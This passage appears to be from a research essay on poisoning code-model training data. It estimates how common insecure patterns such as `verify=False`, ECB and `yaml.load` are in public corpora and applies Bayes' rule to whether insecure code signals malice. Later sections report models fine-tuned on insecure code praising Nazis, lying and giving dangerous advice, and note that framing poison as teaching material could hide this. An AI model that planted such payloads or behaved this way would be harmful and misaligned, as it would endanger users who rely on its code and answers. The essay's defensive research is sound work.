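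CryptoGuard also warns about every web address that begins with `http://`, because these connections are unencrypted. Of 1,645 such warnings, 477 (29 per cent) concerned `localhost`, where the traffic stays on the user's own machine. Chen and colleagues examined the ten methods that produced the most warnings and found that all 610 warnings from those methods concerned local addresses, debugging or placeholders such as `http://example.com/`. These make up 37 per cent of the total, and the true share could be higher because they did not read all the other warnings. They also found that at least 2,602 of the 9,042 warnings about ordinary random-number generators (29 per cent) were ineffectual.

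The table shows these readings next to the replies that Zhang and colleagues received for the corresponding Java classes. The match is only approximate for ECB because their seven reports on the `Cipher` class also covered other weak ciphers.

| Pattern | Harmless or ineffectual, as judged by researchers | Rejected by maintainers, among those who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hashes | 23% | 6 of 7 |
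| ECB | 25% in firmware, 39% in Android apps | 2 of 7 |
| Predictable random numbers | At least 29% | 5 of 5 |
| Unencrypted web addresses | At least 37% | No reports |
| Disabled certificate verification | Not measured | 5 of 9 |

Judging by the researchers' readings, very roughly a quarter to two-fifths of flagged code is harmless for the first four patterns. For cryptographic misuse as a whole, the harmless share in Wickert and colleagues' random sample is 7 per cent, or 17 per cent with the SonarSource tests. Estimates above a half depend on assuming that maintainers' claims are correct. These figures do not justify treating flagged code as mostly harmless, but a builder who deleted all of it would lose a good deal of harmless code.

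All these shares describe code that an analyser flagged. In *From base cases to backdoors*, Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025) examined by hand 5,704 cryptographic calls from 20,508 Android apps, most of which control household devices. They found weak settings that popular analysers miss. In ten cases, the program fetched the name of its cipher from compiled code, where someone reading the Java source would not see it. All ten were misuses, and five explicitly selected ECB. Other programs showed a recommended mode in the source but used ECB. Olaiya and Nadkarni classified these calls by rule and did not establish what harm they did. Still, there is little reason to assume that the harmless share is as high among hidden settings as among visible ones.

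### Disabled certificate verification

Nobody appears to have measured how often disabled certificate verification in public repositories is harmless. The studies contain some relevant cases, but too few to estimate the rate.

Zhang and colleagues sent nine reports about faulty certificate checks. Seven concerned `TrustManager`, the Java component that decides whether to accept a certificate, and two the component that compares the server's name. Maintainers rejected five and responded positively to four. At least some of the rejected code was in tests that accepted every certificate on purpose. The rejection rate was 56 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 81 per cent, and the rate reflects maintainers' opinions rather than actual harm.

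Chen and colleagues examined a much larger sample of 125 warnings from one of CryptoGuard's rules about `TrustManager`, and all 125 were false alarms. This result doesn't show how often it is safe to switch verification off, because the rule is badly designed. It checks the method that lists acceptable certificate authorities, while a different method decides whether to trust the server. The flagged programs could have verified certificates correctly in that second method, which CryptoGuard failed to check because of a bug.

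The most direct recent evidence comes from the Go language, where the setting `InsecureSkipVerify` has the same effect as `verify=False`. In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go*, Andersson and Monperrus (2026) ran four analysers on 328 popular projects that depend on cryptography. The analysers flagged 1,391 lines for problems with encrypted connections, including obsolete protocol versions and disabled verification, and the researchers read 15 of these lines.

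All four analysers had flagged five of the 15. Four of these clearly disabled verification, and the fifth replaced the standard check with the programmer's own. Only the commercial analyser Snyk Code had flagged another five. Three of those were deliberate insecure settings and two were possible security problems. The last five came from the open-source analyser Gosec. Three were false positives, and the other two were insecure only if a developer explicitly turned on a risky option.

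A deliberate setting can still be harmful. Many programs let users skip verification, and the program becomes vulnerable whenever someone does so on a network an attacker controls.

Andersson and Monperrus also left out test files where they could. That makes sense for judging products, but much of the harmless disabled verification is probably in tests, and training data made from whole repositories would include them. None of these studies compares the harmless share in test code with the share in production code. Leaving out test files also does not remove every harmless example. The two researchers read five warnings about short encryption keys on which three analysers agreed, and four were in mock or example code.

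Evidence from released apps is a reason not to assume that a high share of flagged code is harmless. *Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates Android apps automatically while trying to intercept their connections. Its tests included presenting a certificate from an authority that the phone did not trust and a valid certificate for the wrong domain. Of 37,349 popular apps, 8,374 (22.42 per cent) were vulnerable. The weaknesses affected functions such as logging in and downloading code, and lasted a median of more than 1,300 days.

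The 22.42 per cent is a share of apps, so it cannot be used to calculate how many of the places where programmers disabled verification are harmful. An app with ten such places counts once, and an app whose only such place is in code that never runs is not counted. To estimate the harmful share for `verify=False`, researchers would have to randomly sample files containing it from public repositories, including tests, and determine which server each request contacts and what it sends.

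## How common insecure patterns are in the code that models learn from

Perhaps a quarter of flagged code is harmless, but a model builder also needs to know how much code is flagged. Published figures range from one file in 88,000 to well over half of all cryptographic calls. Some of this variation reflects real differences between patterns, but much of it comes from counting different units, such as files or calls.

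### One insecure call, four rates

Python programs often keep their settings in YAML files. The call `yaml.load(f, Loader=yaml.Loader)` is dangerous when the file comes from an untrusted source, because the file can create any Python object, including one that runs a command. The safe alternative, `yaml.safe_load(f)`, creates only simple values such as text, numbers and lists.

Aghakhani and colleagues chose the unsafe call as a payload and counted how often it already occurred in public code. Their collection came from 18,310 GitHub repositories and contained 614,901 Python files, or 5.88 gigabytes, after they had removed duplicates. They found the call 87 times. If each occurrence is in a different file and a different repository, the same 87 calls give these rates:

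| Unit | Calculation | Rate | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| File that makes either call | 87 / 2,242 | 3.9% | 26 |
| Repository | 87 / 18,310 | 0.48% | 210 |
| File | 87 / 614,901 | 0.014% | 7,100 |
| Character of code | 3,393 / 5.88 billion | 0.00006% | 1.7 million |

The first row relies on an estimate, because Aghakhani and colleagues counted the safe call only in part of the collection, holding 40 per cent of the repositories. They found it in 862 files, which suggests about 862 / 0.4 = 2,155 in the whole collection. Adding the 87 files with the unsafe call gives 2,242. For the last row, the unsafe call in their example is 39 characters long, so 87 of them come to 87 × 39 = 3,393 characters.

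The highest rate is about 67,000 times the lowest, although both describe the same 87 calls. A builder who plans to delete every flagged file needs the share of all files, because it shows how much data the deletion would remove. The share among files that make either call is closer to what a code model learns, since training adjusts the model's probabilities at the point where a programmer chooses between `load` and `safe_load`. A rate per character or per token mostly reflects how short the call is, and would be tiny even if every programmer chose the unsafe version.

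### Three payloads in ordinary code

This collection is a good stand-in for a training corpus because Aghakhani and colleagues trained their models on part of it. They also counted occurrences of two payloads for web applications built with Flask, a Python framework. The table shows the safe-call counts scaled up in the same way as before.

| Unsafe call | Occurrences | Safe alternative | Files with the safe call (estimate) | Unsafe share |
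|---|---|---|---|---|
| `jinja2.Template().render()` | 7 | `render_template()` | 3,360 | 0.2% |
| `yaml.load()` with `yaml.Loader` | 87 | `yaml.safe_load()` | 2,155 | 3.9% |
| `send_file()` | 504 | `send_from_directory()` | 220 | 70% |

The first call builds a web page from a template without neutralising special characters. If a visitor enters a script as their name, the page may run it in other visitors' browsers. `render_template()` neutralises these characters by default. The third call sends the visitor a file from any path it receives. If the path comes from the visitor, a request for `../../passwords.txt` can reach a file outside the intended folder. `send_from_directory()` prevents this.

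The unsafe shares are approximate because one call was counted by occurrences and the other by files containing it, but the contrast is still large. An honest programmer almost never writes the first payload in full, whereas `send_file()` is more common than its safe alternative. Aghakhani and colleagues suspected that their attacks were least successful with the first payload because it is so rare.

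Some calls to `send_file()` are safe, so the 70 per cent does not mean that most Flask programmers make a mistake. For example, `send_file("logo.png")` is harmless because the programmer has fixed the path, and using `send_from_directory()` instead would not make the call any safer.

The count of seven may understate how often this behaviour occurs, because a search for the full text `jinja2.Template().render` would miss other ways of writing the same call. For example, a programmer can import `Template` by name and write `Template(page).render()`.

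### Flagged functions in two training sets

In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), Improta, Tufano and colleagues ran the full rule set of Semgrep, a code analyser, on 4,413,130 Python functions from The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models. They included only functions that came with a written description. Semgrep flagged 219,723 of the functions, or 4.98 per cent.

Most of those flags were unrelated to security. More than half of the problems were breaches of good practice, and the most common was opening a text file without specifying its character encoding. About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security problem, which is roughly 44,000 functions, or 1 per cent of the total.

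Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, got a higher figure from a similar source. They ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions and their descriptions from popular GitHub repositories. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them (6.1 per cent), fewer than the 10 to 15 per cent they had expected.

The gap between 1 and 6 per cent probably comes more from the analysers than from the code. For example, Bandit classifies a web request without a time limit as a security problem, while Semgrep classifies it as a best-practice issue. Xia and Alalfi also appear to have removed comments, including any `nosec` marks, before running Bandit, which would have raised the number of flags.

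Changing the analyser can have a far larger effect. Improta and colleagues compare their figure of 4.98 per cent with earlier work by Siddiq and colleagues, who found problems in 39 to 97 per cent of the functions in three training sets. The earlier study used PyLint, which most often flagged indentation and long lines.

Counting packages instead of functions also raises the rate. *A Large-Scale Security-Oriented Static Analysis of Python Packages in PyPI* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Rindell, 2021) ran Bandit on 197,726 packages from Python's public package index and found at least one problem in about 46 per cent. This is compatible with a rate of 6.1 per cent per function. If flags were independent, a package with only ten functions would have a 1 − 0.939¹⁰ = 47 per cent chance of at least one. Real flags cluster, since careless programmers tend to repeat mistakes, but the example shows why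 a high rate per package is a poor guide to the rate per function.

### Cryptographic calls on GitHub

Insecure patterns are much more common in cryptographic code than in code in general. In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) collected 213 call sequences from 42 Java projects on GitHub. A call sequence is the series of library calls that a program makes to complete one task, such as generating a key from a password. They traced each task by hand across several functions and compared the sequence with experts' rules for correct use. The rules covered 206 of the sequences, and 123 of those (59.7 per cent) contained at least one misuse. Hazhirpasand and colleagues had earlier put the misuse rate at 85 per cent of cryptographic uses in Java projects, but noted that not every misuse has severe consequences.

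The 59.7 per cent also includes misuses that are not usually dangerous. One frequent misuse was converting text to bytes without naming the character encoding, which can make a correct file look altered but does not usually help an attacker. The sample is also small, with about five sequences from each of 42 projects, and sequences from one project tend to share the same habits. However, Tony and colleagues did not select projects by popularity, which makes their sample more like a corpus that accepts any repository.

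The second most common misuse, level with the encoding mistake, was relying on an insecure default:

```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

The programmer has named a strong cipher but no mode, so Java's standard library defaults to ECB. An analyser that searches for "ECB" will miss this line, so counts that rely on the name are too low for Java.

These results also need converting before anyone applies them to a whole corpus. Tony and colleagues examined 10,000 test sequences for DeepAPI, an older model trained on 7.5 million call sequences from GitHub, and found a cryptographic call in only about 2 per cent. If 59.7 per cent of those contained a misuse, the rate among all sequences would be 0.02 × 0.597, or 1.2 per cent. The calculation is rough, since DeepAPI's sequences stop at the end of a function while those of Tony and colleagues continue into others, but it shows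 that a misuse rate above a half among sequences with cryptographic calls can correspond to only about one in 80 of all sequences.

### Old and vulnerable files in The Stack v2

Analysers find only the patterns in their rules. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) instead looked for files that programmers had later corrected. They studied The Stack v2, the successor to The Stack. The full collection holds 582,933,549 distinct file versions, and the smallest of its several training datasets, which has the strictest filters, holds 87,175,702.

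Jahanshahi and Mockus relied on Git, the system most programmers use to record changes. Git gives every version of a file an identifier calculated from the file's contents. They looked up the identifiers in World of Code, an archive of the histories of nearly all public projects. If a later change had replaced the version in The Stack v2, they read the programmer's message describing it. They treated words such as "fix", "bug" and "error" as signs that the old version had a fault, and a CVE number as a sign that it had a vulnerability. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

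| | Complete collection | Smallest training version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers later replaced the file version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| The replacement looked like a fix, as a share of those | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Nobody ever changed the file after creating it | 58% | 53% |

Half of the changes that replaced these versions were made in June 2020 or earlier, years before the collection appeared in 2024. Its builders could therefore have used newer versions of many files.

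Jahanshahi and Mockus searched the entire smallest version of the dataset for vulnerabilities. They found 19,944 file versions that programmers had replaced in commits whose messages named a CVE, or about one file version in 4,400 (0.023 per cent). The messages named 6,947 different CVEs.

This complete count is more reliable than their estimates from samples. In a sample of one commit in 128, they had found 756 such file versions. Multiplying by 128, as they suggest, gives nearly 97,000, about five times the complete count. This is probably because projects copy files from one another, so several commits can replace the same version. A sample of commits then gives widely copied files too much weight. The shares of fixes in the table come from the same kind of sample and may have the same bias.

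The count of 19,944 includes some files that were not vulnerable and misses others that were. A programmer may change ten files while fixing a vulnerability in one of them, and the method counts all ten. Risse and colleagues found the same problem in functions labelled vulnerable. The method also misses fixes that do not mention a CVE, and it cannot find faults in the 53 per cent of files that nobody ever changed.

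A low count of CVEs doesn't imply a low base rate for the insecure patterns used as payloads. People usually request a CVE number for a fault in a product that others install, so a short script with `verify=False` will rarely get one, however many copies of it a corpus contains.

### No reliable count of the settings themselves

There appears to be no reliable published count of how often `verify=False`, Go's `InsecureSkipVerify` or ECB mode is used in public repositories that also gives the share in test directories. Several studies came close. Ruohonen and colleagues ran Bandit's rules for disabled certificate verification and weak cipher modes on nearly all of the Python Package Index, but they showed results for individual rules only in charts and did not separate tests from other code. Improta and colleagues excluded every function with "test" in its name, and Andersson and Monperrus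 left out test files where they could.

For Go, even the count that excludes test code is uncertain. In the 328 projects that Andersson and Monperrus examined, the four analysers each reported between 210 and 1,049 problems with encrypted connections, but only 80 lines were flagged by all four. If all 80 concern `InsecureSkipVerify`, as did the five that the researchers read, the setting occurs at least 80 times, or about once for every four projects. It may be much more common, because a line could be flagged by all four only in projects where all four ran, and one analyser failed on 75 projects and another on 27.

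For Python, the results of Improta and colleagues allow a rough upper limit. They list the five most common kinds of security problem, and faulty certificate checks are not among them. The most common kind, unsafe loading of data, accounts for 24 per cent. Let x be the percentage for certificate checks. Each of the other four kinds on the list must be at least as common as x, so

24 + 4x + x ≤ 100,

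and x is at most 15.2 per cent. Since about 1 per cent of all functions had a security problem, at most about 0.15 per cent had a faulty certificate check that Semgrep recognised. The calculation assumes that each function has only one kind of problem. Broken cryptography, which covers MD5 as well as ECB, was fifth on the list, and the same reasoning puts it at no more than 0.19 per cent.

These limits apply to functions that have descriptions and are outside tests. The example of 100,000 Requests files depends on a different figure, the share among functions that use the relevant library. If one function in 50 made a web request, a rate of 0.15 per cent of all functions would be 7.5 per cent of those that do. The 2 per cent invented for that example is therefore plausible, but so are figures several times higher or lower.

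A proper count would have to recognise different ways of writing the same setting. For example, this code also disables verification, but a search for the exact text `verify=False` misses it:

```python
session = requests.Session()
session.verify = False
session.get(url)
```

The researchers would also need to record each file's path, remove duplicates, and count the files that use the library safely. None of this is difficult with a public corpus such as The Stack v2.

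### What corpus builders remove

Corpus builders mainly remove duplicates and code whose licence does not allow reuse. The Stack v2 accepts code with a permissive licence or no stated licence, and lets authors withdraw their work. Its training versions also leave out near-duplicates (files that differ only slightly). If an attacker publishes many near-identical copies of a poisoned file, this can reduce how many end up in the training data.

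The licence check depends on knowing where a file came from. In the smallest training version of The Stack v2, 11.3 per cent of the file versions appeared in more than one project. For 62 per cent of these, Jahanshahi and Mockus found an earlier source than the one recorded, so the recorded source may hold only a copy. About 286,000 file versions came from projects with restrictive licences, which the check should have excluded.

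A builder may also scan for malware, but malware scanners compare files with the signatures of known malicious programs, such as ones that steal passwords. They wouldn't normally flag a payment client with `verify=False`, because it does what its owner intended, even though it leaves the connection open to attack.

Model developers do not appear to routinely filter repository files for insecure patterns. The builders of CodeSearchNet selected functions by licence, length, uniqueness and the presence of a description, but did not check their security. JetBrains and the Qwen team describe no security check on the repository files they train their models on. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes the public repositories these models learn from as largely uncurated and recommends removing code with known vulnerabilities. Companies that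 keep their training data secret may already do so.

Such a filter would discard little code and do little harm to a model's programming ability. Improta and colleagues removed every function that Semgrep had flagged or could not parse, 5.8 per cent of the total. They then trained one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on the full set and another on the cleaned set, and had both write the same 551,641 functions. Semgrep flagged 5.85 per cent of the first model's functions and 2.16 per cent of the second's. On a standard programming test, the first model solved 51 per cent of the problems and the second solved 50 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

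The benefit for security was smaller than these figures suggest. By Improta and colleagues' breakdown, the total number of problems fell by 69 per cent, but security problems fell by only 45 per cent, from about 5,000 to 2,800. This may be because DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, that the researchers could not clean. Xia and Alalfi also compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered functions, but they could not judge the security of most answers because both models wrote so much broken code.

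### Code written by AI

Programmers now publish a great deal of code that AI wrote, and later models will learn from it. Whether this raises the base rate depends on how often AI-written code contains the pattern compared with human-written code. If a is the share of AI-written files in a corpus, and b_H and b_AI are the rates in human and AI files, the overall rate is

b = (1 − a) · b_H + a · b_AI.

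Suppose 2 per cent of human-written files that use Requests contain `verify=False`, and AI wrote 30 per cent of all files that use Requests. If 1 per cent of the AI-written files contain the pattern, the overall rate falls to 1.7 per cent. If 4 per cent do, the overall rate rises to 2.6 per cent. Either way, the number of files with the pattern can grow because there is more code.

*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) provides the most direct measurement of AI-written files in public repositories. The study ran CodeQL on 7,696 GitHub files that it attributed to four AI tools, 7,308 of them to ChatGPT. CodeQL reported at least one finding in 3,568 files (46.4 per cent).

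This rate is higher than the 5 or 6 per cent of functions flagged in training sets, but the two are not comparable because a file can contain many functions and CodeQL applies different rules from Semgrep or Bandit. Comparing AI with human programmers would require CodeQL's results for similar files that people wrote. The sample also omits much AI-written code, because it includes only files that can be traced to an AI tool.

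*WildCode Revisited* (2025) examines code from real conversations with ChatGPT, whether or not the user published it. In about 20 per cent of the conversations whose code used hash functions (54 of 264), the code broke at least one rule. By contrast, the researchers found only 17 cases of weak random numbers in 3,032 conversations whose code used random numbers. AI-written code might therefore raise the base rate for one pattern and lower it for another.

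The experiment by Improta and colleagues allows a fairer comparison, because they ran the same analyser on a model's training functions and on its output. About 1 per cent of the training functions had a security problem. The model trained on all of them produced about 5,000 such problems in 551,641 functions, so at most 0.9 per cent of its functions had one. If other models behaved the same way, AI-written code would barely change the base rate of insecure code. But this was a small model writing single functions, and current models that write whole projects may produce insecure code at a very different rate.

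Analysers are also a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested them on working programs written by models and found that a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than one picked at random. On BaxBench, a benchmark that tests finished applications by attacking them, Semgrep flagged only 32.4 per cent of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. This is less of a problem for estimating how common a particular pattern is, since a researcher can count `verify=False` without deciding whether it does any harm.

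The available measurements do not show whether the base rate is rising or falling. The 2025 study of GitHub files examined AI-written code but did not compare it with human-written code or track changes over time, and there appears to be no similar measurement of public repositories from 2026. To detect a trend, researchers would have to run the same analyser on files from successive years and report each pattern separately, as a share of the files that use the relevant library.

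## Whether insecure code reveals a malicious author

Dangerous code is not proof that its author meant harm. In the study by Fahl and colleagues, the app developers who forgot to remove their test settings shipped dangerous code by mistake. A poisoned sample is written to cause harm, but the file itself can be harmless as long as nobody runs it.

Programmers can write insecure code on purpose without malice, as SonarSource's did to test their analyser. In what follows, a file is malicious if its author wanted the code, or the suggestions a model learns from it, to harm someone. A file is insecure if it contains a given insecure pattern, whether or not the pattern is dangerous there.

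### The probability of malice

Bayes' rule gives the share of insecure files that are malicious:

P(malicious | insecure) = P(insecure | malicious) · P(malicious) / P(insecure).

The denominator counts insecure files from both kinds of author:

P(insecure) = P(insecure | malicious) · P(malicious) + P(insecure | honest) · P(honest).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers wrote 100 of the million files in a collection and put the insecure pattern in 90 per cent of them, while honest programmers put it in 2 per cent of theirs. The pattern would then appear in 90 malicious files and 19,998 honest ones. P(malicious | insecure) would be 90 / 20,088, or about 0.45 per cent, even though attackers write the pattern 45 times as often as honest programmers do.

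Dividing Bayes' rule for malicious files by the same rule for honest files shows how much the pattern can contribute:

P(malicious | insecure) / P(honest | insecure) = [P(insecure | malicious) / P(insecure | honest)] · [P(malicious) / P(honest)].

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. It is largest when attackers write the pattern in every file, which makes it 1 / P(insecure | honest). If honest authors write the pattern in 2 per cent of files, finding it multiplies the odds of malice by at most 50.

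The table varies the numbers but keeps the attackers' rate at 90 per cent.

| Malicious share of all files | Honest files with the pattern | P(malicious \| insecure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 89% |

The second row resembles the earlier example of the Requests files, because the precision of a detector that flags a pattern is P(malicious | insecure) for that pattern. The last row takes its base rate from the rare web-template payload that Aghakhani and colleagues counted. Insecure code can therefore be strong evidence of malice if honest programmers hardly ever write it, but a setting they use regularly, such as `verify=False`, is weak evidence unless attackers are very common. There appears to be no reliable estimate of how common attackers are, so none of these percentages describes a real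 corpus.

Reading the rest of the file helps identify a malicious author only if the file contains something that attackers write more often than honest programmers. A comment such as "turn this back on before release" could come from either. An attacker who copies a real file and changes one expression also copies the original author's variable names, layout and habits.

### The seeds of the elliptic-curve standards

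A long dispute over a set of numbers in US cryptographic standards shows how provenance, the record of where something came from, can settle a question that inspection cannot.

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its security depends partly on the choice of coefficients. For each curve NIST listed a 20-byte number called a seed, which the hash function SHA-1 turns into a value that determines b. This prevents designers from picking b directly, but they could still try many seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness only they knew about. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation.

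The seed for P-256, one of these curves, begins C49D3608. A random number, the hash of a sentence and a value chosen through a long secret search would all look like that, so studying the digits could not reveal the NSA's intentions. The suspicion was still reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out. That record raises P(malicious) in Bayes' rule before anyone looks at the seeds.

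The seeds came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. The usual story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who died in 2023, made them by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, offered a bounty for the original phrases, and a team at Anthropic claimed it in October 2026 with the `drand48` answer.

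Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by reimplementing the procedure. The program starts the generator with the current time in seconds and tries each successive 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gives a valid curve. With the clock at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd seed is the one for P-256.

A chance match is practically impossible. The generator has 48 bits of internal state, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible 20-byte sequences. An unrelated seed would have at most a 1 in 2¹¹² chance of being among them.

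The NSA could still have picked a convenient starting time. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously allows a choice among the first 16 suitable seeds for each second, which makes about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The technique that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for hiding a weakness called for 70 bits of freedom, or about a trillion times as many options. With only a billion, the agency could have hoped to find a weak curve only if the weakness affected at least roughly one curve in a billion, and 25 years of public research have found no such weakness.

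About twice as many seeds pass the known tests as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the gaps. He allows 16 seeds for each starting time to account for them.

The people who repeated the story about the joke were apparently sincere, but they were wrong. An author's own account is therefore useful but not decisive evidence of intent, and so is a maintainer's explanation of an insecure line.

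For a file in a public repository, provenance includes the project's history, the account that published it and any earlier copies. Malice is less likely if a maintainer of ten years added `verify=False` in a change described as a fix for an expired test certificate, and more likely if a new account published the same line in 40 similar projects in one week. Neither record is as conclusive as the seeds, because an attacker can invent a history. Git, for example, lets whoever makes a change set the author's name and the date. An independent archive that copied the project earlier can expose a false date, but it cannot reveal the intent of an author who appears honest.

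### Models trained on insecure code

Researchers have also found that training a model on insecure code can change how it behaves in conversations unrelated to code. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, training the finished models further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a Python task, and the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user.

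According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment and measured it by counting harmful answers to eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The misaligned models scored only 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

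Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request gives the insecure code an innocent explanation. A helpful assistant rarely inserts a vulnerability that nobody asked for, so an unrequested one is evidence of malice. When a teacher asks for a vulnerable example, a helpful assistant and a malicious one would both write it. The likelihood ratio between the two is then close to 1, so the code is no longer evidence of malice.

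Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general account of training. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training data, and that further training changes which character it plays as the assistant. If the training pairs a request x with an answer y, characters likely to give that answer gain weight:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) · P(character).

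The shorter version of Anthropic's *persona selection model* for general readers compares the two cases to a child who learns to be a bully and a child who learns to play one in a school play.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues instead that fine-tuning merely breaks the safeguards that developers had added, so the model falls back on its default behaviour. On this view, no character has to become malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside models, labelled a "toxic persona", that is particularly effective in producing the misbehaviour. This finding favours the account based on characters. The teaching control does too, since the rival view does not readily explain why the same code would leave the safeguards intact when a teacher had asked for it.

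### Incompetence or malice

When *The Persona Selection Model* appeared on a forum, a commenter objected that training on insecure code should perhaps make a model act like a careless programmer. The commenter argued that only a tiny fraction of insecure code is malicious, and that most people who write it mean well but don't know much about security. If the fine-tuned models had behaved well, the theory's supporters could have cited that as a success too, so the result that did occur gives the theory little support.

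One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary accidents. The author estimated that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested `chmod 777`, a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. Another example passes a patient's insurance data to `marshal.loads`, a Python function documented as unsafe for untrusted data. The author thought such behaviour more typical of sarcastic, edgy or malicious people than of well-meaning ones.

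The commenter was not persuaded that insecure code reveals a malicious author. Programmers leave databases open to attack every day, and many type `chmod 777` to get rid of an error message. Even if attackers write this kind of code more often, careless programmers are so numerous that the author of a given piece of insecure code is very unlikely to be malicious.

The author answered that the comparison should be with the same model before fine-tuning. Misbehaviour only has to become more common after fine-tuning, and it is still fairly rare in these models. In the reply as posted, the author also wrote that both sides agree that insecure code is more likely to be malicious than not, which the commenter had denied. The argument works without that premise, because it requires only that P(insecure | malicious) be higher than P(insecure | honest).

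Both positions are consistent with Bayes' rule. The author's argument depends on the insecure pattern raising the probability of malice, and the commenter's depends on that probability staying low. In the invented collection of a million files, the pattern raises it 45-fold but leaves it below half a per cent. The commenter is right about a single file from a stranger. But the fine-tuning examples present one assistant that writes insecure code every time, and repeated evidence can quickly raise the probability of malice.

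Suppose a careless programmer leaves a vulnerability in 40 per cent of tasks and a malicious one in 90 per cent. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 2.25. After 20 in a row, the odds have grown by a factor of 2.25²⁰, or about 11 million, which makes malice much more likely than carelessness even if its starting probability was 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the careless programmer sometimes writes secure code. Someone who has never heard of a risk may repeat the same mistake in every task, in which case the repetition isn't evidence of malice.

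The same reasoning applies to an account with many files. Varied vulnerabilities in every project are more suspicious than one vulnerability, but 20 copies of `verify=False` may only be a habit of the programmer's.

### Using a model's behaviour to look for poison

The teaching control shows that the text around insecure code can change what a model learns from it. The follow-up experiments give several reasons to expect that model builders would miss attacks if they used this effect to look for poisoned data, for instance by training a model on a collection and checking whether it becomes hostile.

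Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure examples with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, so a builder who asked only those questions would have found almost nothing wrong with it. When the researchers told the model to write its answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate rose to 25.0 per cent. With the same instruction and only 20 per cent insecure code, it was still 22.3 per cent. For GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the corresponding rates were 43.3 and 31.2 per cent.

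The teaching examples were a less reliable control than they had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on them and then presented the standard questions as material for a class. The model gave harmful answers 7.1 per cent of the time, although the new wording did not request anything harmful. Models trained on secure code almost never did so under the same wording. GPT-4o trained on the teaching examples gave harmful answers only 0.3 per cent of the time. At least in GPT-4.1, the innocent explanation had partly confined the misbehaviour to requests that resembled the teaching examples instead of preventing it.

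More important for poisoning, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching examples still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original ones. An attacker who wants a model to suggest a payload would probably prefer that it not praise Nazis, because someone would notice. Presenting the poisoned samples as teaching material might therefore help the attacker. Betley and colleagues added their teaching requests to existing insecure code, and an attacker could do the same.

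A hostile model would not prove that an attacker had poisoned its training data. The original controls did not include a collection of real programmers' mistakes, so they did not test whether enough careless code, written in good faith, would have the same effect. The "toxic persona" signal can distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, but it does not identify the files responsible.

The experiments also differ from ordinary poisoning in scale. Dubiński and colleagues found some misbehaviour with as little as 5 per cent insecure code in the fine-tuning data, but a few planted files in a corpus of millions would make up far less. They describe their set-up as small and artificial, but argue that diluted samples in real training could have similar hidden effects.

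None of these experiments tested whether a model could tell planted files from legitimate ones. A direct test would mix poisoned samples with carelessly written code containing the same payloads, hide the labels, and count how many of each the model classified as malicious. The legitimate files would need to include teaching programs and tests, and the attackers would need to be free to imitate them.

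## When a poisoned file cannot be told from an ordinary one

An attacker could copy a real file that contains `verify=False` and publish it from a new account. No test of the text could show that someone had planted it, because an honest programmer wrote every word. The claim that poisoned samples are indistinguishable from ordinary data extends this case to planted files in general. It depends on four premises:

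- Planted files look like the insecure code that honest programmers write.
- The corpus records neither the setting in which the code runs nor the author's intent.
- The defender does not know which payload the attacker has chosen.
- The defender does not use provenance.

### How each premise can fail

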